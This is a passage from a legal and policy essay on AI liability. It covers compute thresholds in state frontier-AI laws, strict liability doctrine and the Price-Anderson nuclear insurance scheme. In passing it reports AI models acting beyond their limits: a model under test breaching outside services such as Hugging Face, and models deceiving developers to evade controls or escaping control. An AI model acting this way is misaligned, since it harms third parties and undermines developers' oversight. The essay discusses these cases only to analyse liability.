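where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens takes about

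6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵

operations, just under the line. The laws also count later training by the same developer, as Seveso adds up different chemicals. If the company spends another 2 × 10²⁵ on further training, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

Training compute is a practical measure because a company knows before training starts roughly how much it will use, so it can tell whether the law will cover it. Larger training runs have also generally produced more capable models.

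But the relation between compute and capability changes every year. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that the thresholds have no strong technical basis. When the Biden administration chose 10²⁶ in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, has projected that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A law meant for a handful of models would then cover hundreds, many of them far behind the most capable ones.

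Better training methods create the opposite problem. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every year, a dangerous model that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 8 × 10²⁵ next year, and a company could build it without coming under the law. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs, to keep much of the ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original Act covered distilled models, but the amendment removed that provision. Some recent models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computing.

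Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. On one science test, the cost of scoring 75% fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. These are costs of running models, not training them, so they don't show that the training compute needed has fallen equally fast. But part of the fall probably comes from smaller models matching older, larger ones, which undermines a fixed compute threshold.

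The revenue test widens the gap. A new company with $5 billion from investors and $50 million in revenue could train one of the most powerful models in the world without having to write a safety framework. It would have to publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but in all three states only large developers can be penalized for failing to do so. By contrast, a chemical plant with 25 tonnes of chlorine is in the upper tier of a major-hazard regime whatever its revenue.

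California's legislature acknowledged these problems in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold itself, which is quicker. The Seveso lists show why speed matters, since legislators repeatedly updated them only after an accident.

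### Triggers based on what a model can do

A capability trigger would apply the rules to any model able to do something dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, however little compute it took to train. The EU's rules partly work this way. They presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", but the developer can try to show that it does not. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, using criteria that include its performance on tests, its autonomy and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU use it. Kierans and colleagues find that most of these criteria leave unclear what would lead the Commission to designate a model.

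A model's capabilities are harder to measure than tonnes of a hazardous substance. A correct explanation of how to make a pathogen shows that the model has that ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester asked badly, and someone else may later get the answer. The developer usually runs the tests and benefits from a low score. It also can't know the result until it has trained the model, and by then someone could already have stolen the model or used it inside the company. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that companies can apply in advance and outsiders can verify, which favors definitions based on compute.

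People also disagree about how to define the capability line. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which the Center for Data Innovation supports because it keeps the category small as the field advances. But if a model can help a novice make a pathogen in 2026, it might be far enough behind the leaders by 2029 to drop out of the category, even though the pathogen would be just as deadly. Under Seveso, a chlorine tank stays on the list even if neighboring sites build bigger ones.

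The reply is that rules for one old model achieve little once dozens of others can do the same thing, and that the newest models are the most likely to have undiscovered abilities. Both points seem right to me, and they support having two separate tests, with a fixed capability threshold for dangers people already understand, such as help with pathogens, and a moving threshold for unknown ones. Compute would serve as a quick first filter to decide which developers must run the tests, and regulators could add smaller models that look dangerous. The Seveso directive similarly names some substances individually and covers others by category.

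### Is a duty limited to catastrophes too narrow?

A narrow duty burdens few companies. A startup that builds a scheduling tool on someone else's model doesn't have to write a safety framework. Engine, which lobbies for startups, argues that rules for the largest models still affect the companies that build on them. Those companies could lose access to a model or pay more for it, but that is a much smaller burden than having to comply themselves.

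The narrow duty also directs companies' and regulators' attention to catastrophic risks first. British military safety cases failed partly because they gave trivial hazards as much attention as deadly ones. A framework that had to cover rude chatbots as well as biological weapons might fail for the same reason, particularly if the trivial cases were easier to measure.

Most of the harm AI does today falls below the threshold for catastrophic harm. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that developers can't be expected to do it alone. The Center for Data Innovation answers that other laws already deal with discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data, and that these rightly apply to whoever uses the system. I think this is a good answer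 for a biased hiring tool, because the employer can check its results. It is weaker for a fault in the model itself, such as an agent that ignores its instructions, because only the developer can fix it for everyone.

The stronger objection to the state laws concerns warning signs. Besides harm from a catastrophe itself, they require a report in three situations:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury;
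- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards, yet the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt. Singer and colleagues note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Developers would not have to report such break-ins either, unless they involved physical injury, the kind of deception described above or catastrophic harm. By contrast, a chemical company in the EU has to report an accident involving 1.25 tonnes of chlorine even if nobody is hurt.

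Lawmakers could fix this by keeping the safety framework confined to catastrophes but requiring reports of any theft of weights or serious loss of control, whether or not it did any harm. California already uses a slightly wider definition in SB 53's whistleblower protections, where a theft of weights that damages property also counts. More reports would mean more work for the state, and Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident reports among the choices California still has to make. But only a few companies train these models, so a regulator with some technical staff should be able to handle the reports.

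The remaining gaps matter less where other law covers the harms that the narrow duty leaves out. Britain kept its general duty when it adopted the Seveso rules, and the three states leave ordinary negligence claims in place. The Senate draft would override state AI laws. If its final text also displaced negligence claims against developers, an accident that injured 40 people could fall outside the federal duty and leave them unable to sue the developer for negligence.

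## Strict liability for ultrahazardous activities, and whether frontier AI is one

The state laws on catastrophic AI risk give victims no new right to compensation. Some American lawyers want courts or legislatures to create one by treating frontier AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting. A company that carries out such an activity must pay for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was.

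### The flooded mine and the American tests

In 1860 John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst down the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's nearby coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, since he knew nothing about the shafts, but in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords held him liable anyway. Under the rule in that case, a person who collects something on their land that is likely to do damage if it escapes must pay for the damage its escape causes, as long as keeping it there is a "non-natural" use of the land.

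*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) traces the modern American doctrine to this case. American courts usually take their test from one of the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. The first Restatement, in 1938, used "ultrahazardous". The Second, in 1977, changed this to "abnormally dangerous" and listed six factors in section 520 for courts to weigh together. The table applies these factors to blasting and, as a first guess, to frontier AI.

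| Factor in section 520 | Blasting in a city | Releasing a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk of some harm | Yes | Disputed, because nobody can measure the chance |
| Harm likely to be great | Yes | Yes, for the accidents that worry experts |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Yes | Probably |
| Not a matter of common usage | Yes | Few companies train such models, but many people use them |
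| Inappropriate to the place | Yes | Hardly applies, since a model can do harm anywhere |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Depends on the project | Disputed |

The Third Restatement, published in 2010, replaced the Second Restatement's list of factors with two conditions in section 20. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The test no longer considers the activity's location or its value to the community. A developer can argue that its models do more good than harm in a state that follows the Second Restatement, but that argument is irrelevant under the Third.

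Henson applied the six factors to a program that helps select patients for extra care and favored White patients over Black ones. She concludes that it arguably qualifies as abnormally dangerous, but she also wants courts to drop the common-usage and place factors in AI cases. Her need to change the test suggests that the program fits it badly. The program is widely used, and careful testing can find and correct this kind of bias, whereas blasting stays dangerous even with a careful crew. A model that could help someone design a pathogen is a better candidate for that label.

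### How courts have kept the rule narrow

English judges have narrowed *Rylands* so much that it is almost useless to an injured person. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), a shell exploded inside a munitions factory and injured a government inspector. She did not allege carelessness, and she lost because nothing dangerous had escaped from the factory's land. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), a council's water pipe leaked into an embankment, which collapsed and left a gas main unsupported. The gas company spent nearly £94,000 on repairs and could not recover it, because piping water to a block of flats is an ordinary use of land. The judges also confirmed that the rule does not cover death or personal injury. Lord Hoffmann said the lawyers had found no reported case of a claimant winning under the rule since the Second World War.

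A frontier model could escape from its developer's computers in the everyday sense, but the people it hurt could not rely on *Rylands*. Britain would need a new statute to make AI developers strictly liable for such harm.

American courts apply strict liability to injuries to people as well as damage to land, but they also limit it. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), a chemical company shipped 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, by rail from Louisiana, and the tank car leaked in a yard near Chicago. The railroad that ran the yard had to spend about $980,000 on the clean-up and wanted the company to pay, whether or not anyone had been careless.

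The federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner, refused to impose strict liability. Acrylonitrile does not corrode tank cars, so the leak probably happened because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect the car, which negligence law could deal with. Posner added that courts must ask whether the activity, rather than the substance, is abnormally dangerous. Otherwise every maker of a hazardous chemical would be liable for harm it later caused in other people's hands.

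A second limit is that strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity ultrahazardous. In *Foster v Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mother mink on a farm in Washington State, and they killed their young. The farmer could not recover under strict liability, because the risk of frightening mink is not why blasting counts as ultrahazardous. If a court put frontier AI in the same category because a model might attack a power grid, a person the model had insulted would still have to sue under ordinary law.

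### Why the seller usually does not pay

A firm that uses dynamite is strictly liable for the damage, but the company that made the dynamite is not, unless the dynamite was defective. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to those who sell or distribute dangerous things. In *Burkett v Freedom Arms* (1985), for example, the Oregon Supreme Court held that the danger must come from the activity itself, and that the danger in selling a gun came from a buyer's misuse of it.

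There are good reasons for this. The user of dynamite decides where to set it off and who is standing nearby, and the manufacturer cannot supervise every quarry. A quarry can also usually pay for the damage, so victims gain little from also suing the manufacturer. This last reason fails when the user is a criminal with no money, as is common in gun cases and would be common in AI cases.

Whether an AI developer looks like a seller depends on how it provides its model. A developer that runs a new model in its own laboratory is the user, so the seller's exemption does not protect it. A company that publishes the model's weights for anyone to download is much more like a gun manufacturer, because it cannot control how people use them. A company that runs the model on its own servers for paying customers falls in between, because it does not choose the customer's purpose but, unlike a gun manufacturer,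 can read the customer's requests and cut off access.

If courts applied the exemption mechanically, a developer could reduce its liability by publishing the weights, even though doing so would give up its power to stop misuse. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, would treat hosting as part of the dangerous activity. The company that hosts a model and the person who uses it might then be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect full damages from either.

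### Does serious risk remain after reasonable care?

Anyone who wants to treat frontier AI as ultrahazardous needs to show that care cannot make it safe. Porcaro takes the evidence from developers, who describe models that are quickly getting better at breaking into computer systems. The developers' safeguards are bound to be imperfect, so some risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever they do.

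Porcaro's main example is a series of break-ins that came to light in July 2026. An OpenAI model under test had breached at least four outside services, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible for that breach. But Porcaro also says the company tested the model with few safeguards, which makes this a poor example of danger that remains *despite* care. It resembles the leaking tank car, since a jury could easily decide that a company should notice when its own software is attacking someone.

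In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (July 2026), Gabriel Weil makes an argument that is harder to answer. Weil says, in a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". A model might pass every test its developer knows how to run and then start stealing passwords after release. The developer could have avoided this only by not releasing the model.

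Frontier AI poses a real risk, but it is hard to show that the risk is "highly significant", as strict liability requires. Quarries have set off millions of blasts, so a court knows roughly what to expect from the next one. No frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind experts fear, and they disagree widely about the chance that one will. Weil expected this condition to be the contested one. A judge could find the risk highly significant because the possible harm is enormous, even if it is unlikely, but another judge could reasonably disagree on the same evidence.

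Henson favors strict liability partly because AI is so unpredictable that a plaintiff would struggle to show that the harm was foreseeable, but the Third Restatement requires a *foreseeable* risk for strict liability too. Courts could reconcile the two by requiring plaintiffs to show that the general danger was foreseeable, such as a model attacking computers on its own, but not the particular way it happened. Frontier developers have themselves warned of that danger.

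Many AI harms would not qualify even if a court accepted all this. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not stolen data or lost money. None of the July break-ins appears to have hurt anyone. Porcaro thinks courts might extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack also has physical effects, such as shutting down a hospital.

### Will frontier AI stay uncommon?

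Training a frontier model takes so much computing that only a few companies can afford it. Weil therefore concludes that such training is not a matter of common usage, at least with current technology.

Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous abilities will not stay rare. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that openly available Chinese models would match the hacking ability of Anthropic's newest model within 18 months. Once dozens of companies offer such models, a court could hardly call the activity uncommon. Under the Third Restatement, common usage rules out strict liability.

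Whether frontier AI is uncommon enough for strict liability depends on how a court describes the activity. "Training and releasing the most capable models" will always be uncommon, because only a few models can be the most capable. But if the activity is "releasing a model that can attack a power grid", the description will cover more companies every year. Once the activity is common, a developer could escape strict liability for a model just as dangerous as the one that first attracted it.

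Activities in common usage are exempt from strict liability, and an official comment to the Third Restatement may bring frontier AI within that exemption. The comment treats electric wires and gas mains as being in common usage because they reach most people's homes, even though a single company may run them all. AI models also reach people's homes and offices. However, one reason for the exemption is that people impose the risks of common activities on each other, as drivers do. The public imposes no comparable risk on AI developers, and someone infected by a pathogen made with a model's help may never have used the model.

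### Can victims prove what happened inside a laboratory?

Courts have accepted difficulty of proof as a reason for strict liability before. In *Siegler v Kuhlman* (1972), a trailer full of gasoline broke loose from a truck in Washington State. A 17-year-old drove into the spill and died in the fire. The state's supreme court held the trucking business strictly liable, partly because fires like this destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

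The evidence in an AI case would survive, but the developer would have it. Porcaro adds that even with the evidence, judges and juries might have to make sense of cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required. Under strict liability, they would not have to decide that.

Ramakrishnan thinks that scholars exaggerate the problem of opacity. Courts can decide whether an employer supervised a worker properly without understanding the worker's brain, and they could likewise look at what an AI developer knew, how long it tested and why it released the model. Early cases give him some support. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch before Google. OpenAI denies carelessness, but the allegation shows that plaintiffs can find out much about a developer's decisions.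 According to LexBlog's summary of his paper on insurance and AI harms, Mark Geistfeld also rejects the usual argument that developers should be strictly liable because their models are opaque.

Weil's Noema article *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that a plaintiff today must prove not only that the developer was careless, but also that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. Suppose a developer tested a model for one week when it should have tested for eight, and the model later gave a patient fatal advice. The patient's family must show that seven more weeks of testing would probably have revealed the fault. That may be impossible, because nobody can trace the advice back through the model's inner workings.

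Ramakrishnan answers that courts already relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. If a manufacturer fails to warn about a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have read and obeyed a warning. In *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998), a naval hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. No one could prove that the normal dose would have been harmless. The court still ruled for her husband, reasoning that an overdose is wrongful because it makes such illnesses more likely.

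These precedents would probably help the patient's family, but only if a judge were willing to extend them, and a family deciding whether to sue cannot count on that. Strict liability would remove the question about the seven weeks, but the family would still have to show that this model's advice caused the death. Ramakrishnan suspects that judges might become stricter about causation if they never heard evidence of the developer's carelessness.

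### Who should bear the cost of a decision to release?

Weil's last premise is that negligence liability does not control activity levels, which here means how many models a developer releases and how widely. He argues that if no precaution could have prevented a model's behavior, a court cannot find that the developer failed to take one.

Ramakrishnan denies that negligence has this limit, because a court can find that releasing a model was careless. In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts rarely question some decisions, such as a driver's choice of a longer, prettier route, but he attributes this to social custom, which tolerates ordinary driving. No custom permits a company to release software that might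 steal or kill. In his view, a developer that told a jury it could not have controlled its model would invite punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish.

He has found no developer that has tried this defense. In the Raine case, for example, OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps. That observation supports Weil's argument as much as Ramakrishnan's, because if the jury believes OpenAI, the family gets nothing even if the model did what they allege.

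The drug case is also easier than most AI cases would be, because clinical trials give a court figures for a drug's benefits and side effects. For a frontier model, the court would have to weigh millions of uses against a danger that nobody can quantify. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence law allows a jury to find a release negligent, but a developer could expect to win many of these cases. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, was still calling in October for three changes to the law.

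### The benefits a developer cannot collect

Ramakrishnan's objection that developers cannot charge for much of the good their models do applies even to single answers.

Suppose people ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe to take. The average answer is worth $1 in total, of which the developer earns 5 cents. One answer in a million helps somebody harm themselves, at a cost of $500,000. The expected harm per answer is

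$500,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.50,

so society gains 50 cents each time the chatbot answers. Under strict liability, the developer earns 5 cents and expects to pay 50, so it loses 45 cents and will train the chatbot to refuse. Under negligence, a court should find that answering was reasonable, so the developer keeps its 5 cents and the chatbot answers.

One traditional reply comes from *Powell v Fall* (1880), an English case in which sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack. The judge thought that if a machine's earnings would not cover the damage it did, the public was better off without it. This is wrong in cases like the chatbot example, where the public is better off with the chatbot even though its earnings cannot cover the damage it does.

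Weil, following Shavell, would solve the problem with subsidies. Developers would pay for all the harm, and the government would separately pay them for benefits they could not charge for. This works in theory but would be very hard to administer. A $1 billion grant would not change the chatbot's answers, because the developer would keep the grant and still lose 45 cents on each answer. The government would have to pay about 50 cents for every answer of this kind, and set other prices for answers about chemistry, computer code and everything else. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could do this, and thinks a court should not adopt strict liability on the assumption that one will.

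The objection is weaker for a model that can design pathogens, since the public gains little from being able to buy that ability. Hacking ability is more difficult because defenders need it as much as attackers do. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) summarizes an economic model in which a provider sells the same AI service to attackers, defenders and ordinary users. Liability raises the price for all three. Attackers and defenders both spend less, so attacks succeed as often as before but waste fewer resources. But ordinary users lose access, and targets that expect compensation defend themselves less. In the model, if access to cybersecurity tools is fixed and the service is worth having, a monopoly provider should sometimes bear part of the harm but never all of it.

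### Misuse, and the line around dangerous abilities

Another objection is that strict liability could make developers pay for harm that others cause deliberately or carelessly. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Holding the developer liable seems wrong, just as it would be wrong to hold a programming textbook's author liable. A developer also shouldn't be automatically liable when a university carelessly adapts the developer's model and the result misdiagnoses patients.

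This is a good objection to strict liability for everything an AI model does, which *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls a "siren song" in the scholarship. It is weaker against Weil's and Henson's narrower proposals, which would apply strict liability only where an ability or a use is abnormally dangerous. Designing a new pathogen unaided is abnormally dangerous, but teaching people to program isn't.

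Ramakrishnan replies that nobody can draw this line clearly. A model's ability to attack a water system on its own is presumably on the dangerous side, but he asks where a court should put the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. Finding flaws in sophisticated code could help an attacker, but software companies also need to do it to repair their products. The only sensible way to sort such abilities is to weigh their likely harm against the reasons for releasing them, which is already a negligence analysis.

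He is right about hacking, but unclear cases are common in this area of law. Courts have also had to decide which chemicals and which kinds of blasting count as ultrahazardous. A legislature could name the clear cases, such as help with biological weapons, and leave the rest to negligence law. It would have to update the list, as the EU has repeatedly done with its list of Seveso substances.

Limiting strict liability to dangerous abilities only partly answers the misuse objection. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen, the developer would still pay for a crime that it did not want and may have tried hard to prevent. The case for making the developer pay is that it created the unusual danger, could have withheld the model, and is the only party with money. But the same rule would bankrupt careful and reckless developers alike. This objection is weaker if nobody yet knows how to make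 such a model safe to release, since no developer that released one could then be called careful.

### Would developers stop looking for dangers?

Ramakrishnan worries that any threat of lawsuits discourages testing, and he thinks strict liability would make this worse in one respect. When a criminal uses a model that runs on the developer's servers, a plaintiff may be able to prove it from the company's logs. If the developer has published the weights, there may be no record. Both negligence and strict liability therefore give a developer a reason to publish weights, although this is usually the riskier choice. Under negligence, a jury might find that publishing was unreasonable, which gives the developer a reason to be cautious. Under strict liability, the jury never considers that choice, so the threat of liability doesn't deter a developer that expects not to be traced.

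Axios reported the opposite view, that liability gives companies a financial reason to find risks and test for them before release. Strict liability should do this better than negligence, because a developer that must pay for harm even from flaws it didn't know about can save money by finding them first.

Both effects are plausible, and which one is stronger probably depends on whether victims can trace the harm. Weil argued in a commentary for LawAI that AI harms will often be traceable to particular systems and companies, though not perfectly. Tracing is likely to be possible when a developer runs an agent itself, since the agent's targets will usually keep records of the attack. It is much less likely for a small model that thousands of people have downloaded and altered. Strict liability would work well for such models only if regulation set rules on record-keeping.

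### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan accepts that some victims should not have to prove carelessness in detail. If a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, its behavior is strong evidence that somebody failed to test it or ignored the results. He would let the family take the case to a jury on that evidence alone, without expert witnesses. The jury could find for the family but would not have to. He also discusses a stronger version, in which the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

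Courts already use similar reasoning when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, because barrels do not normally fall on people unless someone has been careless. The rule would also help families who might not find an expert willing to testify, since many of the experts who understand frontier models have worked for the developers, still own shares in them, or need their permission to study the models.

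He suggests that courts identify a malfunction by asking whether the model did something that would be a serious crime or a deliberate wrong if a person had done it, or whether it broke a clear expectation of safety. He would also widen negligence law to cover some financial and emotional harm, such as harm from a sales agent's fraud.

For rogue agents, Ramakrishnan's rule gives nearly the same result as the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, which also judges an agent's conduct by the standard for humans. If an agent steals identities on its own, both approaches let the victims sue without analyzing the developer's tests. If the developer took every reasonable precaution, it would still have to pay under Weil's bill but could win under Ramakrishnan's rule. Weil and Ramakrishnan therefore disagree most about accidents that care cannot prevent, which are the reason the doctrine of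 ultrahazardous activities exists.

The malfunction rule does little about misuse. A model that helps a skilled criminal write a worm, one harmless-looking function at a time, has not obviously malfunctioned, so the worm's victims would have to prove negligence.

Private Law Theory's *Abraham and Sharkey, 'Untangling AI Liability'* summarizes a middle position, in which courts would apply different rules to different AI harms. Ramakrishnan is open to some strict liability for malfunctions under product law, though he notes that product law may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. Strict liability for ultrahazardous activities could apply to internal use because it does not depend on a sale. This is its clearest advantage for accidents like the July break-ins.

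### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for legislatures to adopt. Its summary, Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), declares frontier AI development an ultrahazardous activity, but only when a model causes catastrophic harm. That means any of the following, in one event or over any 12 months:

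- at least 100 deaths;
- at least 500 serious injuries;
- at least $1 billion in property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. Companies that train or control these models would be liable to victims without proof of carelessness or a defect. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect full damages from any one of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to each one's contribution to the harm. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving any version of the model.

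Universities, end users and businesses that deploy a model would be exempt from this liability. The bill would also void contracts that make such businesses cover a developer's losses. The exemption reverses the traditional rule, under which the user of dynamite is liable and the manufacturer is not. This change makes sense for a small company that rents access to a model it cannot inspect or repair. Plaintiffs could still bring negligence and other existing claims against anyone.

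The Institute avoids the objections that rest on existing doctrine by writing the rule into a statute. A developer could not argue that it was only a seller, or that powerful models had become common. The arguments about what negligence law can already do are also somewhat weaker against the bill, because it adds a claim without removing any existing ones. A victim of a smaller accident could still rely on Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule if courts adopted it.

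The bill also bases liability on an accident's results, so a court would count casualties and add up damage instead of facing the hard question of whether an ability such as finding software flaws is abnormally dangerous. But the cutoff is abrupt. If an accident killed 99 people, seriously injured 499 and did $900 million in damage without disrupting critical infrastructure, every victim would have to prove carelessness or find some other claim. If one more person died, none of them would have to. "Significant disruption" has no numerical threshold, so lawyers would argue about whether a two-hour power cut qualified.

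AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes a different way for liability to cover catastrophes, in which people could sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. The Institute's bill would impose no strict liability if an escaped model came close to shutting down a power grid but failed by luck.

The threshold answers much of the objection about benefits. A developer need not fear strict liability each time its chatbot discusses a medicine, because one death is far below the line. But the bill also adds up harm over 12 months. Suppose a model answers 2 billion medical questions a year and one answer in 20 million contributes to a death. That makes

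2,000,000,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 100

deaths, enough to cross the line, even if the same model had saved thousands of lives. If courts read the 12-month rule this way, the most widely used models would face strict liability for ordinary mistakes, and their developers would again have a reason to make them refuse. Legislators could prevent this by adding up only those harms that have a common cause, such as one computer worm that spreads for months.

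The misuse objection remains largely unanswered. The developer would no longer be liable for the programming student who steals from one wallet, but might be liable for a student who writes a worm that does $2 billion of damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes a worm that a person wrote with ordinary help from a model. The Institute's summary has no such exclusion, so the outcome would depend on whether a court thought the model had caused the harm. Causation would also be uncertain for any model that thousands of people had downloaded, because victims would have to show which model the attacker used.

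The threshold also limits strict liability to the accidents whose damages are most likely to exceed a developer's assets. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives developers weaker reasons for care than negligence does in such cases. The Institute itself describes the danger as a failure so large that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb" it. Its summary includes no requirement that developers carry insurance or set money aside, so the victims of the largest accidents could receive the smallest share of the full compensation they are owed.

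## How the Price-Anderson Act pays for a nuclear accident

Unlike the Future of Life Institute's bill, the Price-Anderson Act makes sure money is available after an accident. It also limits the total anyone has to pay, but leaves the question of who is liable mostly to state law.

### Why Congress capped liability

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build and run reactors, but the companies could not buy enough insurance. Insurers had no record of reactor accidents to base premiums on. By pooling their resources they could offer $60 million of cover, and they had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021). A government study of March 1957, known as WASH-740, estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people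 and cause $7 billion in property damage. Power companies and equipment makers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry unless the law limited their liability.

The Act, passed that September, aimed to guarantee money for victims and to remove the threat of ruinous claims. Operators bought the $60 million of private insurance, and the federal government promised another $500 million. The Act capped total liability at the combined $560 million, which was 8% of the property damage in the government's worst case. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld this cap without dissent in *Duke Power v Carolina Environmental Study Group*, because it was rationally related to Congress's wish to encourage private nuclear power.

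Congress later moved the government's share of the bill to the industry. From 1975 it required the owner of every large reactor to pay up to $5 million after an accident at any of them. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, these promises were worth

80 × $5 million = $400 million,

which, with the $160 million of private insurance then available, came to exactly $560 million. The federal promise to large reactors had shrunk to nothing. Congress raised the payment to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, and the NRC adjusts it for inflation every five years. In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The expiry date matters mainly for new reactors, since existing ones keep their cover for as long as they operate.

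### Following the money

Suppose an accident at a large reactor contaminates the surrounding farms and towns. Private insurance for that site pays first. Once claims pass $500 million, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme share the rest through a retrospective premium, which they owe only because the accident has happened. Using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the most they would pay is:

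| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 reactors × $158.0 million | $15.0 billion |
| **Total before surcharge** | | **$15.5 billion** |
| Surcharge of 5% | 95 reactors × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| **Liability cap** | | **$16.3 billion** |

Official documents give different totals because some leave out the surcharge, which the owners owe only if claims and legal costs exceed $15.5 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* includes it and gives "more than $16 billion". The American Nuclear Society puts the total at about $16.1 billion, which is what 94 reactors would provide. The pool also includes a 95th reactor, San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which no longer operates.

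The cap therefore depends on the size of the industry. The cap falls by about $166 million when a closed reactor leaves the pool and rises by the same amount when a new one joins. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that owners plan to restart three closed reactors.

Suppose an accident caused $10 billion in damage, which is well below the cap. Private insurance would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors would pay the remaining $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion even if the accident happened at another company's plant, while an operator at fault with only one reactor would owe $100 million. The retrospective premium gives every owner a reason to care about the others' safety, but it does not charge a careless owner more per reactor.

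The money would also arrive slowly, because an owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor per year. Collecting the full premium and surcharge would take almost seven years. The NRC can ask Congress to advance the missing funds, which the industry then repays with interest.

Some owners might not be able to pay. The insurers would cover up to $30 million of missed payments after one accident, which is less than a fifth of what a single reactor could owe. The NRC can also guarantee the payments, and in return it can take a claim on the plant and its revenue, or revoke the license. Testimony to the US Senate in 2002 questioned whether the companies that had bought reactors from traditional utilities would have the money. It cited a finding by Congress's auditors that the NRC's checks on these companies did not adequately ensure that they would.

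If damage might exceed the cap, a federal court takes control of the fund. The insurers and owners can't pay out more than 15% of the limit, or about $2.4 billion, without the court's approval. The court approves a plan that divides the money between injuries, property damage and illnesses that may not appear for years. The President has 90 days to send Congress a plan for compensating everyone else in full. In the Act (OpenJurist, *42 U.S.C. § 2210*), Congress promises to take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" and keeps the option of taxing the nuclear industry. But the Act does not specify a source for the money, and a future Congress could decide to pay less.

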